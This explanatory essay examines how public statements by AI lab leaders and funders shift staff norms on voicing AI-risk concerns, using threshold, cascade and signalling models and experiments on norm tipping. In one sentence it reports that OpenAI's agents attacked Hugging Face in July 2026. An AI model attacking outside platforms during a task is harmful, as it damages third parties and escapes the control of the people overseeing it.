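# How the public conduct of AI lab leaders and funders shapes what others feel free to say and do

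## Who watches whom in an AI lab, and what a norm is

Labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Employees, grantees, officials and job applicants watch how the heads of these companies behave in public and infer what they can safely say themselves. For example, a junior researcher at OpenAI in October 2026 might think that AI development is moving too fast and wonder whether to post that under her own name. She would know that senior staff at Anthropic warned of catastrophe in September while still working there. She would also know that her colleague Tomek Korbak wrote on September 11 that he was "very happy" to be allowed to criticise OpenAI, and that OpenAI had fired him by October 1.

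It is unclear what a colleague should conclude from OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers who had been posting about AI safety. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, partly in work that involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three call these reasons pretexts and say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies it. In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), the three also predicted that the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. They are in a dispute with their former employer, but their prediction could come true even if OpenAI's account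 is entirely right, because whether a colleague stays quiet depends on why she believes they were fired.

### What a norm is

A norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls beliefs about what other people do and will do *empirical expectations*, and beliefs about what other people think one ought to do *normative expectations*. On her account, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises, people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they hold the right expectations about others. A habit does not depend on these expectations. Most people brush their teeth in the morning and would do so whatever their neighbours did, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) treats tooth-brushing as a practice that no norm supports.

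Suppose a lab has a norm of keeping doubts inside the company. A researcher there expects her colleagues not to post their worries on social media, and expects them to think less of anyone who does. If several colleagues start posting, the first expectation weakens, and if the chief executive thanks them for it, the second weakens too. A leader who posts his own doubts weakens both expectations, because he breaks the norm himself and shows that he approves of doing so.

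A leader could change what staff say in public about AI without changing their opinions of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates what a person believes people ought to do from what she believes *others* believe they ought to do, and notes that often only the second affects behaviour. A 1969 study it cites found that whether people discriminated depended mainly on what they thought society expected of them, and less on their own view of what was right.

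Norms are also hard to see from outside. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described starving hunter-gatherers, the Ik, who hunted alone so that nobody could oblige them to share the kill. An observer would have seen no sharing, even though the norm of sharing was why they hunted alone. Similarly, lab staff who post nothing about risk may be obeying a norm of silence, or they may not be worried.

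### Signals and mistaken beliefs

People can't directly observe what a colleague expects or what a boss will punish, so they rely on signals. A *signal* is an observable act from which others infer something they cannot see. When a manager puts her phone away as a trainee begins to speak, others in the room infer that she wants to listen. A *costly signal* is one whose sender would lose a lot by sending it falsely, which makes it more credible than words alone. A director who delays a launch for safety and loses his bonus sends a more costly signal than one who only says that safety comes first.

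Statements about AI risk can fall between the two. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes a post by Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, in which he wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. He was describing a sacrifice he was willing to make, whereas a researcher who resigns over the same fear actually gives up a salary and any shares she has not yet earned. Even then, her loss is evidence that she means what she says, but her forecast may still be wrong.

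Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Ten employees who each get a private email about a pay freeze all know about it, but if they hear of it in one meeting, each also knows that the other nine know. A researcher who had recently left a lab told CNN, in an interview excerpted by Slashdot, that fear of AI is a common subject at Silicon Valley parties. Many insiders therefore know that others are worried, but each knows this only from her own conversations. A post that the whole company reads can make that worry common knowledge in an afternoon.

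One problem that can arise without common knowledge is *preference falsification*, which means misstating one's views in public because of social pressure. An accountant does this when he thinks a merger is foolish but praises it in front of the partners. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused senior people in the industry of a mild form of it. In posts quoted by The Washington Times (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "will couch their phrasing in the press to sound ..." but express fear in private. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, added that more senior employees are more concerned. These are two insiders' impressions, unsupported by a count. If both are right, a newcomer who relies on press interviews will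 underestimate how worried the people above her are.

That newcomer would be partway to *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most people privately reject a view but wrongly believe that most others accept it. An office can keep up a weekly meeting for years because everyone thinks that everyone else finds it useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from 1972 in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Such a group can change its behaviour without anyone changing their private views, but its members have to learn what the others think. People also differ in how many others they must see act before they act themselves, a number that theorists call a threshold.

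*Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that speaking up will not bring punishment or ridicule. For example, a nurse may point out a surgeon's slip because the last nurse who did so was thanked. Researchers on organisations call speaking up *voice*, meaning that someone takes a concern or suggestion to people with the power to act on it. An *elite cue* is a position taken by a prominent person that others use as a shortcut to form their own. A salesman who has never read a draft law, for instance, may oppose it because his chief executive does. A lab leader's public statement may increase psychological safety, making people who already worry less afraid to say so, or it may act as an elite cue, giving people with no settled view something to repeat. These effects are hard to tell apart from outside because both lead more people to say what the leader said.

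### The parties

Founders and executives hire, fire and decide what the company builds. Senior researchers run teams or have reputations of their own. They watch the executives and are watched by the staff below them. *Leader* here means anyone in either group whose conduct many others observe. Junior staff have the most to learn about what is acceptable. *Researchers United?*, an essay a venture capitalist wrote for Brookings in early 2025, says new hires may also be more enamoured with their employer and slower to raise critical questions, though it otherwise argues that AI staff hold more power than their bosses.

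A *funder* is a grantmaker, donor or investor whose money an organisation or a person's work depends on. Funders watch for signals as well as sending them. One OpenAI investor told Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. A leader can also be a funder. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also a donor, and he dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

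Outsiders include policymakers, journalists, job applicants and the general public. They see mainly what the others choose to publish, but they still react to it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026 after statements by researchers and chief executives. The mixture of voices has also irritated people in Washington. Curi quotes a source close to the Trump administration who thought researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a force in policy, while a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

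### Why lab leaders are so visible

Junior employees at AI labs are more likely than those in most industries to learn what senior colleagues privately think of the company, partly because many labs began as research groups that prized openness. Curi describes "largely freewheeling" policies under which staff boast, insult rivals and argue about the AI race on X. Staff also pay attention to what others post about them. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer quoted by Gizmodo, wrote that if a post about the company goes viral, someone inside will probably read and consider it.

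*Reflections on OpenAI* (French-Owen, 2025) reports that nearly everything at the company ran on the workplace chat service Slack, and that French-Owen received about ten emails in his whole time there. In the year he describes, OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000, and by the end of it he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people pick up new norms quickly when they change groups, as students do when they join a faculty. A company made up mostly of newcomers has few long-serving employees to learn from, which probably makes the conduct of the best-known people count for more.

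Leaders at these firms are worth watching because so much money depends on their decisions. Founders still run the two labs most in the news, with Sam Altman and Brockman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic. Training a single model can cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and Brookings concedes that the people at the top control those budgets. Staff also have a great deal of their own money at stake, since they take much of their pay in company shares. In September 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan. An employee who alarms the public may lower the value of her own and her colleagues' shares, so she has reason to check how the founders feel about that.

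The field also has few employers. Coxon worked at OpenAI before he moved to Anthropic, which was itself founded by OpenAI employees who left over safety worries, as Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman recall in *'Gambling with our lives'*. Someone who falls out with one lab will meet former colleagues at the next, so a reputation for trouble or for courage follows them. The best researchers are also scarce, which protects them. An AI technologist told the venture capitalist in Brookings that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and competition for hires in 2025 pushed pay for the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars. These researchers can risk annoying a chief executive, but a second-year engineer who copies their tone may be wrong to think she is equally safe.

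### Four explanations of agreement

In September 2026 the chief executives of several labs called for slower development, and so did many of their staff. At least four processes could have produced this agreement, so it does not by itself show that one group led and the other followed. The processes differ in how much a leader's conduct matters.

The most obvious possible explanation is *influence*. Staff see what a leader says or does, and then change their views or feel free to voice the ones they had. If so, staff should shift after the leader speaks, and those who noticed the statement should shift more than those who missed it. But influence has limits. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) relays an Axios report that some employees suspected their leaders were too focused on winning the race to care about the danger of unreleased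 systems. Axios based its report on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources.

Agreement can also arise through *selection*, without anyone influencing anyone, when people who already agree with a leader join or stay and the rest go elsewhere. Brookings mentions an urge at some labs to hire only "true believers". In *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, the Chinese commentator 不懂经 (2026) noted that eight former lab employees interviewed by New York Magazine knew of the risks before they joined, and even joined because of them. What changed later was their trust in the leadership. Selection also happens through departures. In February 2026, CNN (2026) reported a wave of researchers and executives leaving labs, some with warnings that their employers were moving too fast. Where selection occurs, a survey that followed the same individuals would find their opinions steady while the staff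 around them changed. The effect may be weak, though, because according to Brookings the people who replace those who resign often have similar ideas.

In *pressure from below*, staff influence leaders. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and the company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. If this explanation is right, staff should move first, and leaders should give way most readily to the people they most need to keep. Some staff told CNN, in the report that Slashdot excerpted, that their bargaining power will shrink as AI systems learn to do their jobs, which is a reason to use it now.

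OpenAI explains its change of policy differently. A spokesperson told Curi that internal debate is a good thing, but that the company ultimately bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology and how quickly that technology is advancing. This explanation relies on a *common shock*, an event that moves leaders and staff at the same time without either influencing the other. There were many possible shocks in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Nolan writes that this and similar incidents spooked many researchers inside the labs. The effects of a common shock should appear even at a company whose leaders have said nothing. Employees have an interest in taking credit for a change of policy, and a company has an interest in denying that its staff forced the change.

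Speaking first doesn't prove that someone influenced the others. A chief executive who sees a revolt coming can make a public statement before it happens, and pressure from below then looks like influence from above. Staff may also have argued a point on Slack for weeks before anyone posted it on X, and outsiders would date the debate from that post.

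## Models of how one visible person can change a norm

One person who speaks openly can sometimes lead a whole company to do the same, even if nobody's opinion changes. The same act may have no effect at another company where staff hold much the same opinions. Sociologists and economists have built several models that could explain the difference. They had riots, revolutions and office politics in mind, but most of the models apply to anyone deciding whether to speak.

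### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the crowd that must have joined before that person sees the benefits of joining as exceeding the costs. Some people have a threshold of zero and will riot alone, while others wait until 80% or 90% of the crowd has joined. A timid radical and a bold moderate can have the same threshold, so it doesn't measure conviction. Thresholds also depend on what a person has to lose. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it, and a new hire at a lab is probably in a similar position to the untenured teachers.

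Suppose all 100 staff at a lab would like to say publicly that AI development is moving too fast, but each has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues they must see post before they will post too. One person has a threshold of 0 and would post whatever the others did. Nobody has a threshold of 1, two people have a threshold of 2, and one person has each threshold from 3 to 99. The first person posts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two posts, so nobody else posts.

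If a senior researcher also speaks, however many others have spoken, there are two speakers, so the two people with a threshold of 2 join in. That makes four speakers, which is enough for the people with thresholds of 3 and 4, and so on until all 100 staff have spoken. The senior researcher set this off by raising the number of speakers from one to two, without persuading anyone that AI is dangerous.

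A visible punishment can reopen the gap. If the company fires someone for posting, everyone with a non-zero threshold might need to see three more speakers than before, which would raise the lowest of those thresholds to 5. The first person and the senior researcher still speak, but nobody follows them, though again nobody has changed their mind about AI. It would now take four senior people speaking unconditionally to bring in everyone else.

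Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds, the number of others who must riot before they join in, run from 0 to 99 without a gap. Everyone ends up rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only one person riots, breaking a window. He imagined newspapers blaming the full riot on a crowd of radicals and the broken window on a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds differ by one person. Someone who compares a lab whose staff speak out with one whose staff stay quiet could make the same mistake and conclude that the two groups have different views.

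If F(x) is the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share who have spoken by time t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r(t)) = r(t). The result can be very sensitive to how thresholds are spread out. Granovetter considered 100 people with an average threshold of 25 and a bell-shaped spread around it. When the standard deviation is below about 12.2, at most about six people join. Just above that figure, nearly all of them do. He also calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random from a city where thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 99, about half of the crowds produce no rioters or only one, purely because of who happened to turn up.

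Some people's actions also count for more than others'. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man with a threshold of 50% stands in a crowd of 100 where 48 people are rioting. He knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of them rioters, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers. By his weighted count, 63 out of 120 are rioting, or 52.5%, so he joins. Staff may give a founder extra weight in the same way. If the first post at the imaginary lab had counted as two, the original process would have run to the end without any help.

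This model may make the leader look more necessary than she is. In Granovetter's version, people never act before their threshold is met and always act once it is. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds some randomness, so that the chance of joining rises smoothly, reaching 50% at the threshold, and people can drop out again. With a little randomness, small gaps between people's thresholds mattered much less, and groups that lacked anyone to start them sometimes started anyway. On the less random of the paper's two main settings, someone who is waiting for five speakers and sees two would speak about 35% of the time in each round, so the punished lab would probably not stay at two speakers for long. That rate seems too high for employees who fear dismissal, since they are unlikely to speak out on a whim. Even so, a leader who speaks just before many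 others do may only have led them to speak sooner.

### Hidden opinions

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. The economist Timur Kuran suggested where they come from in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). In his model, a person chooses which side to support in public by weighing her reputation against her integrity. Each side rewards its own supporters, and a bigger side can reward them more. But she dislikes saying something she doesn't believe, and dislikes it more the further it is from her real view. Formally, she picks the public position y that maximizes R(y) + N(y | x), where x is her private position, R is the benefit to her reputation and N is the satisfaction of being honest. She ignores her effect on the outcome because one person's support barely changes it.

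People who strongly dislike the status quo therefore publicly oppose it while the opposition is still small. Milder opponents wait and falsify their preferences, which helps convince others that the status quo is popular. They decide when to switch based on how much support they *expect* the opposition to have. In one of Kuran's diagrams, everyone publicly supports the government. If people come to expect that less than 20% will back the opposition, its support falls back to zero, but if they expect more than 20%, it grows until everyone has switched. In another diagram, with fewer private opponents and weaker rewards for joining them, no change in expectations could start a revolution. Someone who changes only what people expect of each other therefore relies on discontent that already exists.

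This would explain why some revolutions surprise even the revolutionaries. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran left the country, the CIA judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini predicted the Shah's fall in public, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive. Nobody could tell how many opponents the Shah had, because many of them pretended to support him.

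Kuran thought a leader could help an opposition in several ways. Khomeini organised strikes and demonstrations, which made the opposition look larger and the Shah's fall more likely. He also persuaded people that they would be better off under an Islamic government, and his movement made it dangerous to be on the losing side. The equivalents in a lab are milder. A founder who says that most of his colleagues are frightened changes what staff expect of each other. If he explains why he is frightened, he may change their private opinions, and if he promises to protect critics, he makes criticism less risky.

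Leaders can also start a cascade by accident. Kuran attributed the French and Iranian revolutions largely to a loosening of repression. The Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts, which helped the opposition grow. Lab leaders who relax the rules on public comment, confident that few staff have complaints, might likewise be surprised by how many speak out.

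Interviews conducted after a norm has changed can be misleading. Kuran expected that after a revolution people would exaggerate how early they had turned against the old order, making it look more fragile than it was. Some people will also pretend to support the new order. Many who marched against the Shah, for example, had done well under him. Similarly, if alarm about AI becomes the accepted view at a lab, some of it may be feigned.

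One can also use the theory to explain almost any sudden change after the fact, unless someone measured people's hidden opinions beforehand, for example in an anonymous survey. Kuran thought that several generations of talented leaders might fail to start a revolution because too few people privately wanted what they offered.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein built on this work in *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996), which cites Kuran and uses the term *norm cascade* for a rapid shift towards a new norm. His examples were the fall of communism and the attack on apartheid. He thought that people who set out to change norms, whom he called *norm entrepreneurs*, could succeed because many people follow norms they feel little allegiance to. As it becomes easier to express a new norm, more people abandon the old one, until those who still follow it face disapproval.

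*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) credits legal scholars at the University of Chicago with the idea and applies it to governments. It argues that a norm spreads slowly until a critical mass accepts it, then spreads fast and is eventually taken for granted. It also suggests that when people feel the need to justify an action, they are probably breaking a norm. The United States gave reasons for continuing to use land mines in South Korea, which it would hardly have done if it did not recognise a growing norm against them. By the same test, if a lab's chief executive feels obliged to explain why the company is not slowing down, there is probably some norm in favour of slowing down.

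Speed alone does not show that a cascade took place, however, because a common shock can also make many people speak at once.

### Prominent people and long memories

People in Granovetter's and Kuran's models respond to what others are doing now or are about to do. *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2011) examines how a norm can outlast the people who started it. In its model, each person overlaps with one predecessor and one successor, and chooses once between two actions, High and Low. High stands for cooperation, but it could equally stand for speaking openly. If two people who meet both choose High, each gains β. Someone who chooses High and meets someone who chose Low loses α, and Low always earns nothing. A few people are committed to High or to Low regardless of the payoff. Everyone else chooses the action with the higher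 expected payoff.

Each newcomer gets only an unreliable private signal of what her predecessor did. But a few people are *prominent*, meaning that everyone who comes later sees exactly what they did. Similarly, a recruit at a lab may hear conflicting stories about whether colleagues used to speak up, but she and everyone else can look up what the founders said in public.

She should choose High if

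(1 − λ) × P(predecessor chose High) + λ × P(successor will choose High) ≥ α / (α + β),

where λ is the weight she gives to her successor. The right-hand side measures how risky it is to be alone. If a lone speaker loses twice as much as each of two speakers gains, it is 2/3.

What everyone knows a prominent person did can outweigh rumours about what others have done since, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that people care equally about matching their predecessor and their successor, that one person in ten always speaks and one in ten never does, and that the strongest rumour is only twice as likely to be heard if it is true as if it is false. After a prominent person has kept quiet, newcomers assume that nearly everyone since has too, so one who hears the most encouraging rumour possible still puts the chance that her predecessor spoke at only 18%. If the prominent person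 spoke, a newcomer who hears the most discouraging rumour still puts that chance at 82%.

With these numbers, if the risk of being alone is below 0.45, everyone who calculates will speak regardless of what happened before. If the risk is between about 0.54 and 0.86, they all copy the last prominent person, so two labs with identical staff and rewards could have opposite norms for years. These results hold for the equilibrium Acemoglu and Jackson concentrate on, the most cooperative one, which has as much High as people's expectations of each other can support.

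If a prominent person breaks a norm of silence, her successor will probably speak too, but her predecessor has probably kept quiet. In this example, the left-hand side of her calculation is at most 0.54, so she will stay silent if the risk is 2/3. Only someone who would speak whatever the consequences can then change the norm, like the senior researcher who prompted the 100 staff to act. If a lone speaker loses only as much as two speakers each gain, the risk falls to 0.5, and a prominent person will speak if she has heard something encouraging enough about her predecessor. An ordinary person with the same information is less willing to, because her successor may mistake her speaking for silence.

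The prominent person's influence also depends on everybody seeing her act. Acemoglu and Jackson compared her with someone whose action the next person sees perfectly but later people do not. This less visible person is no more willing to choose High than the prominent one, and in some cases less, because the next person can't rely on later people to know about the action and behave accordingly. A founder who privately reassures one team should therefore have less effect, even on that team, than one who says the same in public.

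The effect of her example may still fade. In the numerical case, this can happen when the risk is above 0.86, which means a lone speaker loses more than about six times what each of two speakers gains. The person who follows a prominent speaker knows that her predecessor spoke. The next person has to allow for the chance that her own predecessor was one of the few who never speak, and if the rumours are bad enough, she keeps quiet. The person after that has to allow for this too, so she is even more pessimistic. Each also expects her successor to doubt her. Open speech becomes steadily less common until it settles at some lower level or another prominent person appears. At a still higher risk, open speech never takes hold. Silence can fade in the same way when the risk of speaking alone is fairly low, here between 0.45 and 0.54.

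In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, history also had more influence on behavior when each generation contained several people, because each person's actions had less effect on what later people saw. An ordinary employee will find it harder to change the norm in a company of 3,000 than in a team of ten.

The model's assumption that everyone does better if all choose High fits labs badly. It implies that no calculating leader would deliberately move people from High to Low, but the founders of a company that is about to sell shares may well prefer silence. Acemoglu and Jackson's prominent people only set an example, whereas a chief executive also sets the pay-offs and can make speaking riskier by firing someone.

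### What a signature proves

When a leader makes a view easier to express, it becomes harder to tell whether the people expressing it believe it. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) models an audience that tries to work out what a speaker thinks, and reports experiments on whether Donald Trump's popularity made people more willing to express xenophobic views. The model has two types of people, A and B. Nobody knows how common each type is, but everyone sees public news about it, such as an election result. People like to act on their own views, but in public they also like to be seen as the same type as their listeners.

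Each person treats her own opinion as evidence about other people's. For example, if the share of type A is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, someone of type A should expect it to be 50% on average, and someone of type B should expect 33%. Members of each group therefore tend to overestimate how many people agree with them. News that type A is common makes people more likely to act like type A in public, but in private they still do what they prefer. A person of type B pretends to be type A only if she thinks more than half of her audience is type A. A lab leader's statement could have the same effect as the election result if it changes what staff think their colleagues believe.

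Suppose that 30% of a lab's staff think AI development should slow down, and someone circulates an open letter saying so. If only those 30% sign, every signature is sincere. If half of the other 70% also sign under pressure, 65% of staff have signed, and the chance that a given signer believes in the letter is 0.3/0.65, or about 46%. The number of signatures has more than doubled, but each one is weaker evidence of what the signer believes. If the pressure is instead against signing, so that half of the believers are afraid to sign and nobody else wants to, every signature is sincere, but not signing no longer shows that someone disagrees with the letter.

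| Who signs | Signers per 100 staff | Chance that a signer believes it | Chance that a non-signer believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the believers | 30 | 100% | 0% |
| The believers and half of the others | 65 | 46% | 0% |
| Half of the believers | 15 | 100% | 18% |

An outsider who knows only the number of signatures can't tell which of these cases she is looking at. Sixty-five signatures could come from 65 believers, or from 30 believers and 35 people who want to fit in. To find out, she would need some measure of what staff say in private.

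The 46% case also requires the non-believers to misjudge their colleagues. In the model of Bursztyn and colleagues, they sign only because they think most of their colleagues believe in the letter, when only 30% do. This mistake is called pluralistic ignorance, and a leader could cause it by overstating how many people agree with him. A boss with the power to promote people could get the same signatures without anyone being mistaken, but the model doesn't cover that case, because its audience can only think well or badly of the speaker.

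Pressure to sign helps sincere signers in one way. Anyone who publicly expresses an unpopular view must mean it, so people who dislike the view know whom to blame, but once the view is popular, they have to allow that the speaker may only be going along with the majority. In their second experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues found that people punished speakers less when the view was popular. A researcher who calls for a slowdown after her chief executive has done so may be safer partly because colleagues who disagree can't be sure she means it.

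### Yes-men and leading by example

The economist Canice Prendergast published a theory of "yes men" in 1993. Bursztyn and colleagues describe its central idea as a rational incentive for managers to agree with their supervisors in order to look competent. A boss often can't check directly whether a subordinate's work is right, so he compares it with his own impression. A subordinate who knows this will try to guess what the boss thinks and move her report towards it.

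For example, a manager at a lab suspects that a new model has about a 10% chance of helping someone build a weapon. An engineer runs tests and privately concludes that the chance is closer to 40%. If her bonus depends on whether the manager thinks she did the tests well, she may report 20%. The manager is relieved that the tests roughly agree with him, and doesn't realise that her figure partly reflects his own opinion. This can happen without either of them being seriously dishonest, and the manager may sincerely want the truth. He could make her pay depend less on his judgement of her work, but then she would have less reason to run careful tests. Prendergast thought that firms face this trade-off and may sometimes do best without performance pay.

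A leader who talks openly about risk may make it easier for worried staff to say that they are worried, but may also make their technical reports less accurate. If the manager announces that he is terrified of the new model, the engineer has a reason to report 60%.

Benjamin Hermalin's 1998 theory of leading by example concerns a leader who knows something and staff who must decide whether to believe him. Suppose that ten people share the proceeds of a project equally, and only the leader knows whether it is promising. He gains whenever the others work harder, even on a poor project, so he would call it promising in either case. The others know this and ignore what he says. But if he works late on the project himself before asking the others to, they can infer that it is a good one, because the effort would not be worth it to him on a poor project.

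Hermalin also found that a team may do better when only the leader knows the truth than when everyone does. People who share the proceeds are normally tempted to leave the work to others, but a leader who has to convince his team works harder than he otherwise would, which makes up for some of the lost effort.

A lab founder can say that safety comes first whether or not it is true, just as a leader can call every project promising. Moving his best engineers from the next product to safety testing would be a costly signal, but a weaker one if the testing also helped to sell the product or won him good publicity before a share sale. Acemoglu and Jackson see this kind of leadership as different from, but complementary to, the kind they model. In their model, the prominent person has no special knowledge, and people follow her because they know that everyone else has seen her too.

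### How the predictions differ

Suppose a founder publicly calls for slower AI development, and within a month most of his staff say the same. All of these models could explain this, but they predict different details.

If Granovetter is right, labs with almost identical staff will often differ widely in how many people speak out, because of one or two individuals. Staff who needed to see few others speak will have spoken before those who needed to see many. A survey of average opinion at each lab would poorly predict where many staff spoke out. If Kuran is right, an anonymous survey taken before the founder's statement would have shown that worry was already widespread, although nobody inside or outside the company had realised it. If private worry appeared only after the statement, the founder would have changed people's minds rather than made them willing to say what they already thought.

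Only Acemoglu and Jackson's model makes a prediction about people who were not there when the founder acted. Staff hired years later should still be influenced by what the founder did, provided everyone knows about it, and the effect should last longer where people lose less by speaking alone. The model of Bursztyn and colleagues implies that as more people sign under pressure, each signature becomes a less reliable guide to what the signer thinks, and opponents of a slowdown judge individual colleagues who call for one less harshly.

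The yes-men theory predicts that technical reports will change as well as public statements. Estimates of a model's danger should move towards the founder's view, mostly among people whose pay he influences and on questions that no test can settle. They should move back if he becomes more relaxed about the danger. In Hermalin's theory, the founder convinces people by what he gives up, and his fame is irrelevant. Colleagues who watched him delay a profitable product should be more convinced than the much larger audience that read his post about it.

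## Experiments on leaders and norm change

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a founder influenced his staff, because of selection and common shocks. Experimenters can deal with both problems by appointing leaders themselves and comparing groups that have leaders with groups that don't.

A chief executive usually makes statements to staff and uses money as an incentive at the same time, so in a real company it is hard to know which of the two staff are responding to. *Do Leaders Affect Ethical Conduct?* (d'Adda, Darai, Pavanini and Weber, 2014) therefore studied dishonesty in a laboratory. The researchers set up competing groups that could earn more by being dishonest. They chose the leaders at random and varied whether a leader could make statements to the group or use money as an incentive.

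### Why a group can get stuck

A group can keep to a norm that nearly all its members would like to drop, even when they all know this about each other. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020; published in PNAS in 2021) showed this with 1,020 students in San Diego, in 54 groups, most with 20 members.

In each round, a computer paired every student with another member of the group, and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from choosing blue. But in every round each student had some chance that green would become the colour that earned them more, and eventually this happened to everyone. Partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the group were choosing the other colour, so the first students to try green paid the largest penalties.

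Andreoni and colleagues told all the students how fast preferences would change. This ruled out pluralistic ignorance, because after enough rounds they could all work out that most of the group would be better off with green.

The group's tipping threshold is the share of people choosing green at which a person who prefers green should join them, even if she thinks her own choice will influence nobody. It equals

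0.5 − 0.5 × b/p,

where b is what she gains by choosing her preferred colour and p is the largest possible penalty. If b is 40% of p, the threshold is 30%. If b is only 14% of p, it is 43%.

Some people expect their own choice to speed up the change, so they need to see a smaller share of others choosing green before they do. For someone who expects to bring the change forward by γ rounds, that share is 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × b/p, and she will go first if it is zero or less. In a group with a threshold of 43%, she must expect to bring the change forward by more than six rounds to go first, whereas one and a half rounds is enough in a group with a threshold of 30%. From their estimates of how these beliefs varied among the students, Andreoni and colleagues estimated that only about one person in 100 who preferred green would go first in the 43% group, compared with more than half in the 30%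 group.

Nine versions of the experiment, with six groups each, gave these results:

| What the experimenters changed | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from the preferred colour | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| A poll of preferences in round 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |
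| Information on what other groups had come to prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster news of what others chose | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| A bonus for the earliest to choose the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |

The model had predicted that groups would switch if their threshold was below about 35% and would not switch if it was higher. The prediction was correct for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four versions. With six groups per version, the difference between three switches and five could easily be due to chance, but the difference between none and five is unlikely to be.

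The students who set their own penalties made it harder for themselves to escape by raising the penalties over time, especially after a mismatch had lost them a lot of money. Something similar could happen at an AI company if staff who have suffered from a public row become the most eager to discourage the next one.

The poll is the most useful version for judging whether a group needs a leader. Five of the six groups switched, even though the poll didn't change anyone's earnings or appoint a leader. The students already knew roughly how many people preferred green, so the poll probably worked by giving them a reason to expect the others to switch at about the same time.

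Faster news had no such effect. One group changed quickly, but in the others fewer people tried green than in the baseline groups, probably because they could see at once that hardly anyone else was trying it. Staff at a company where everyone follows the same chat channels can also quickly see that nobody has joined a colleague who spoke up.

Those who tried green early tended to be more willing to take risks and to dislike conformity more. Men and women did not differ significantly. Even in groups that changed, most early movers earned less than they would have if everyone had chosen blue throughout. The bonus produced early movers in all six groups offered it, but three of those groups still failed to tip. Andreoni and colleagues think this is because a bonus for the boldest does not motivate slightly less bold people, whom a group also needs in order to tip. A donor who gives an award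 to the first critic at a lab might face the same problem.

### Appointed leaders

*The power of leadership in changing social norms in heterogeneous societies* (Galeotti, Krutaj and Villeval, 2026) added leaders to this design. It also had some members of a group come to prefer the new norm well before others. This seems closer to an AI lab, where a safety researcher may decide the company should change course years before a sales engineer does.

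Without leaders, the outcome depended on whether fast or slow changers were more common. A minority of fast changers could not overturn the old norm. When fast changers were the majority, most groups adopted the new norm, but their members' welfare suffered greatly during the change. In this type of experiment, both partners lose when they choose differently, and this keeps happening while half the group has moved and half has not. In the study by Andreoni and colleagues, the small groups earned the least of all because their transitions took so long.

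Leaders whom the experimenters appointed were highly effective at moving groups to the better norm, whatever the mix of fast and slow changers, and the change cost less. Galeotti and colleagues attribute this to the leaders coordinating what people expected of each other, which is also the best explanation of why the poll worked. Neither study compared the poll with a leader, so an anonymous staff survey, published inside a company, might do as much as a speech by its founder.

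Leaders can do more than speed up a change that was coming anyway. In groups where fast changers were a minority, the norm changed only when there was a leader, at least within the length of the experiment.

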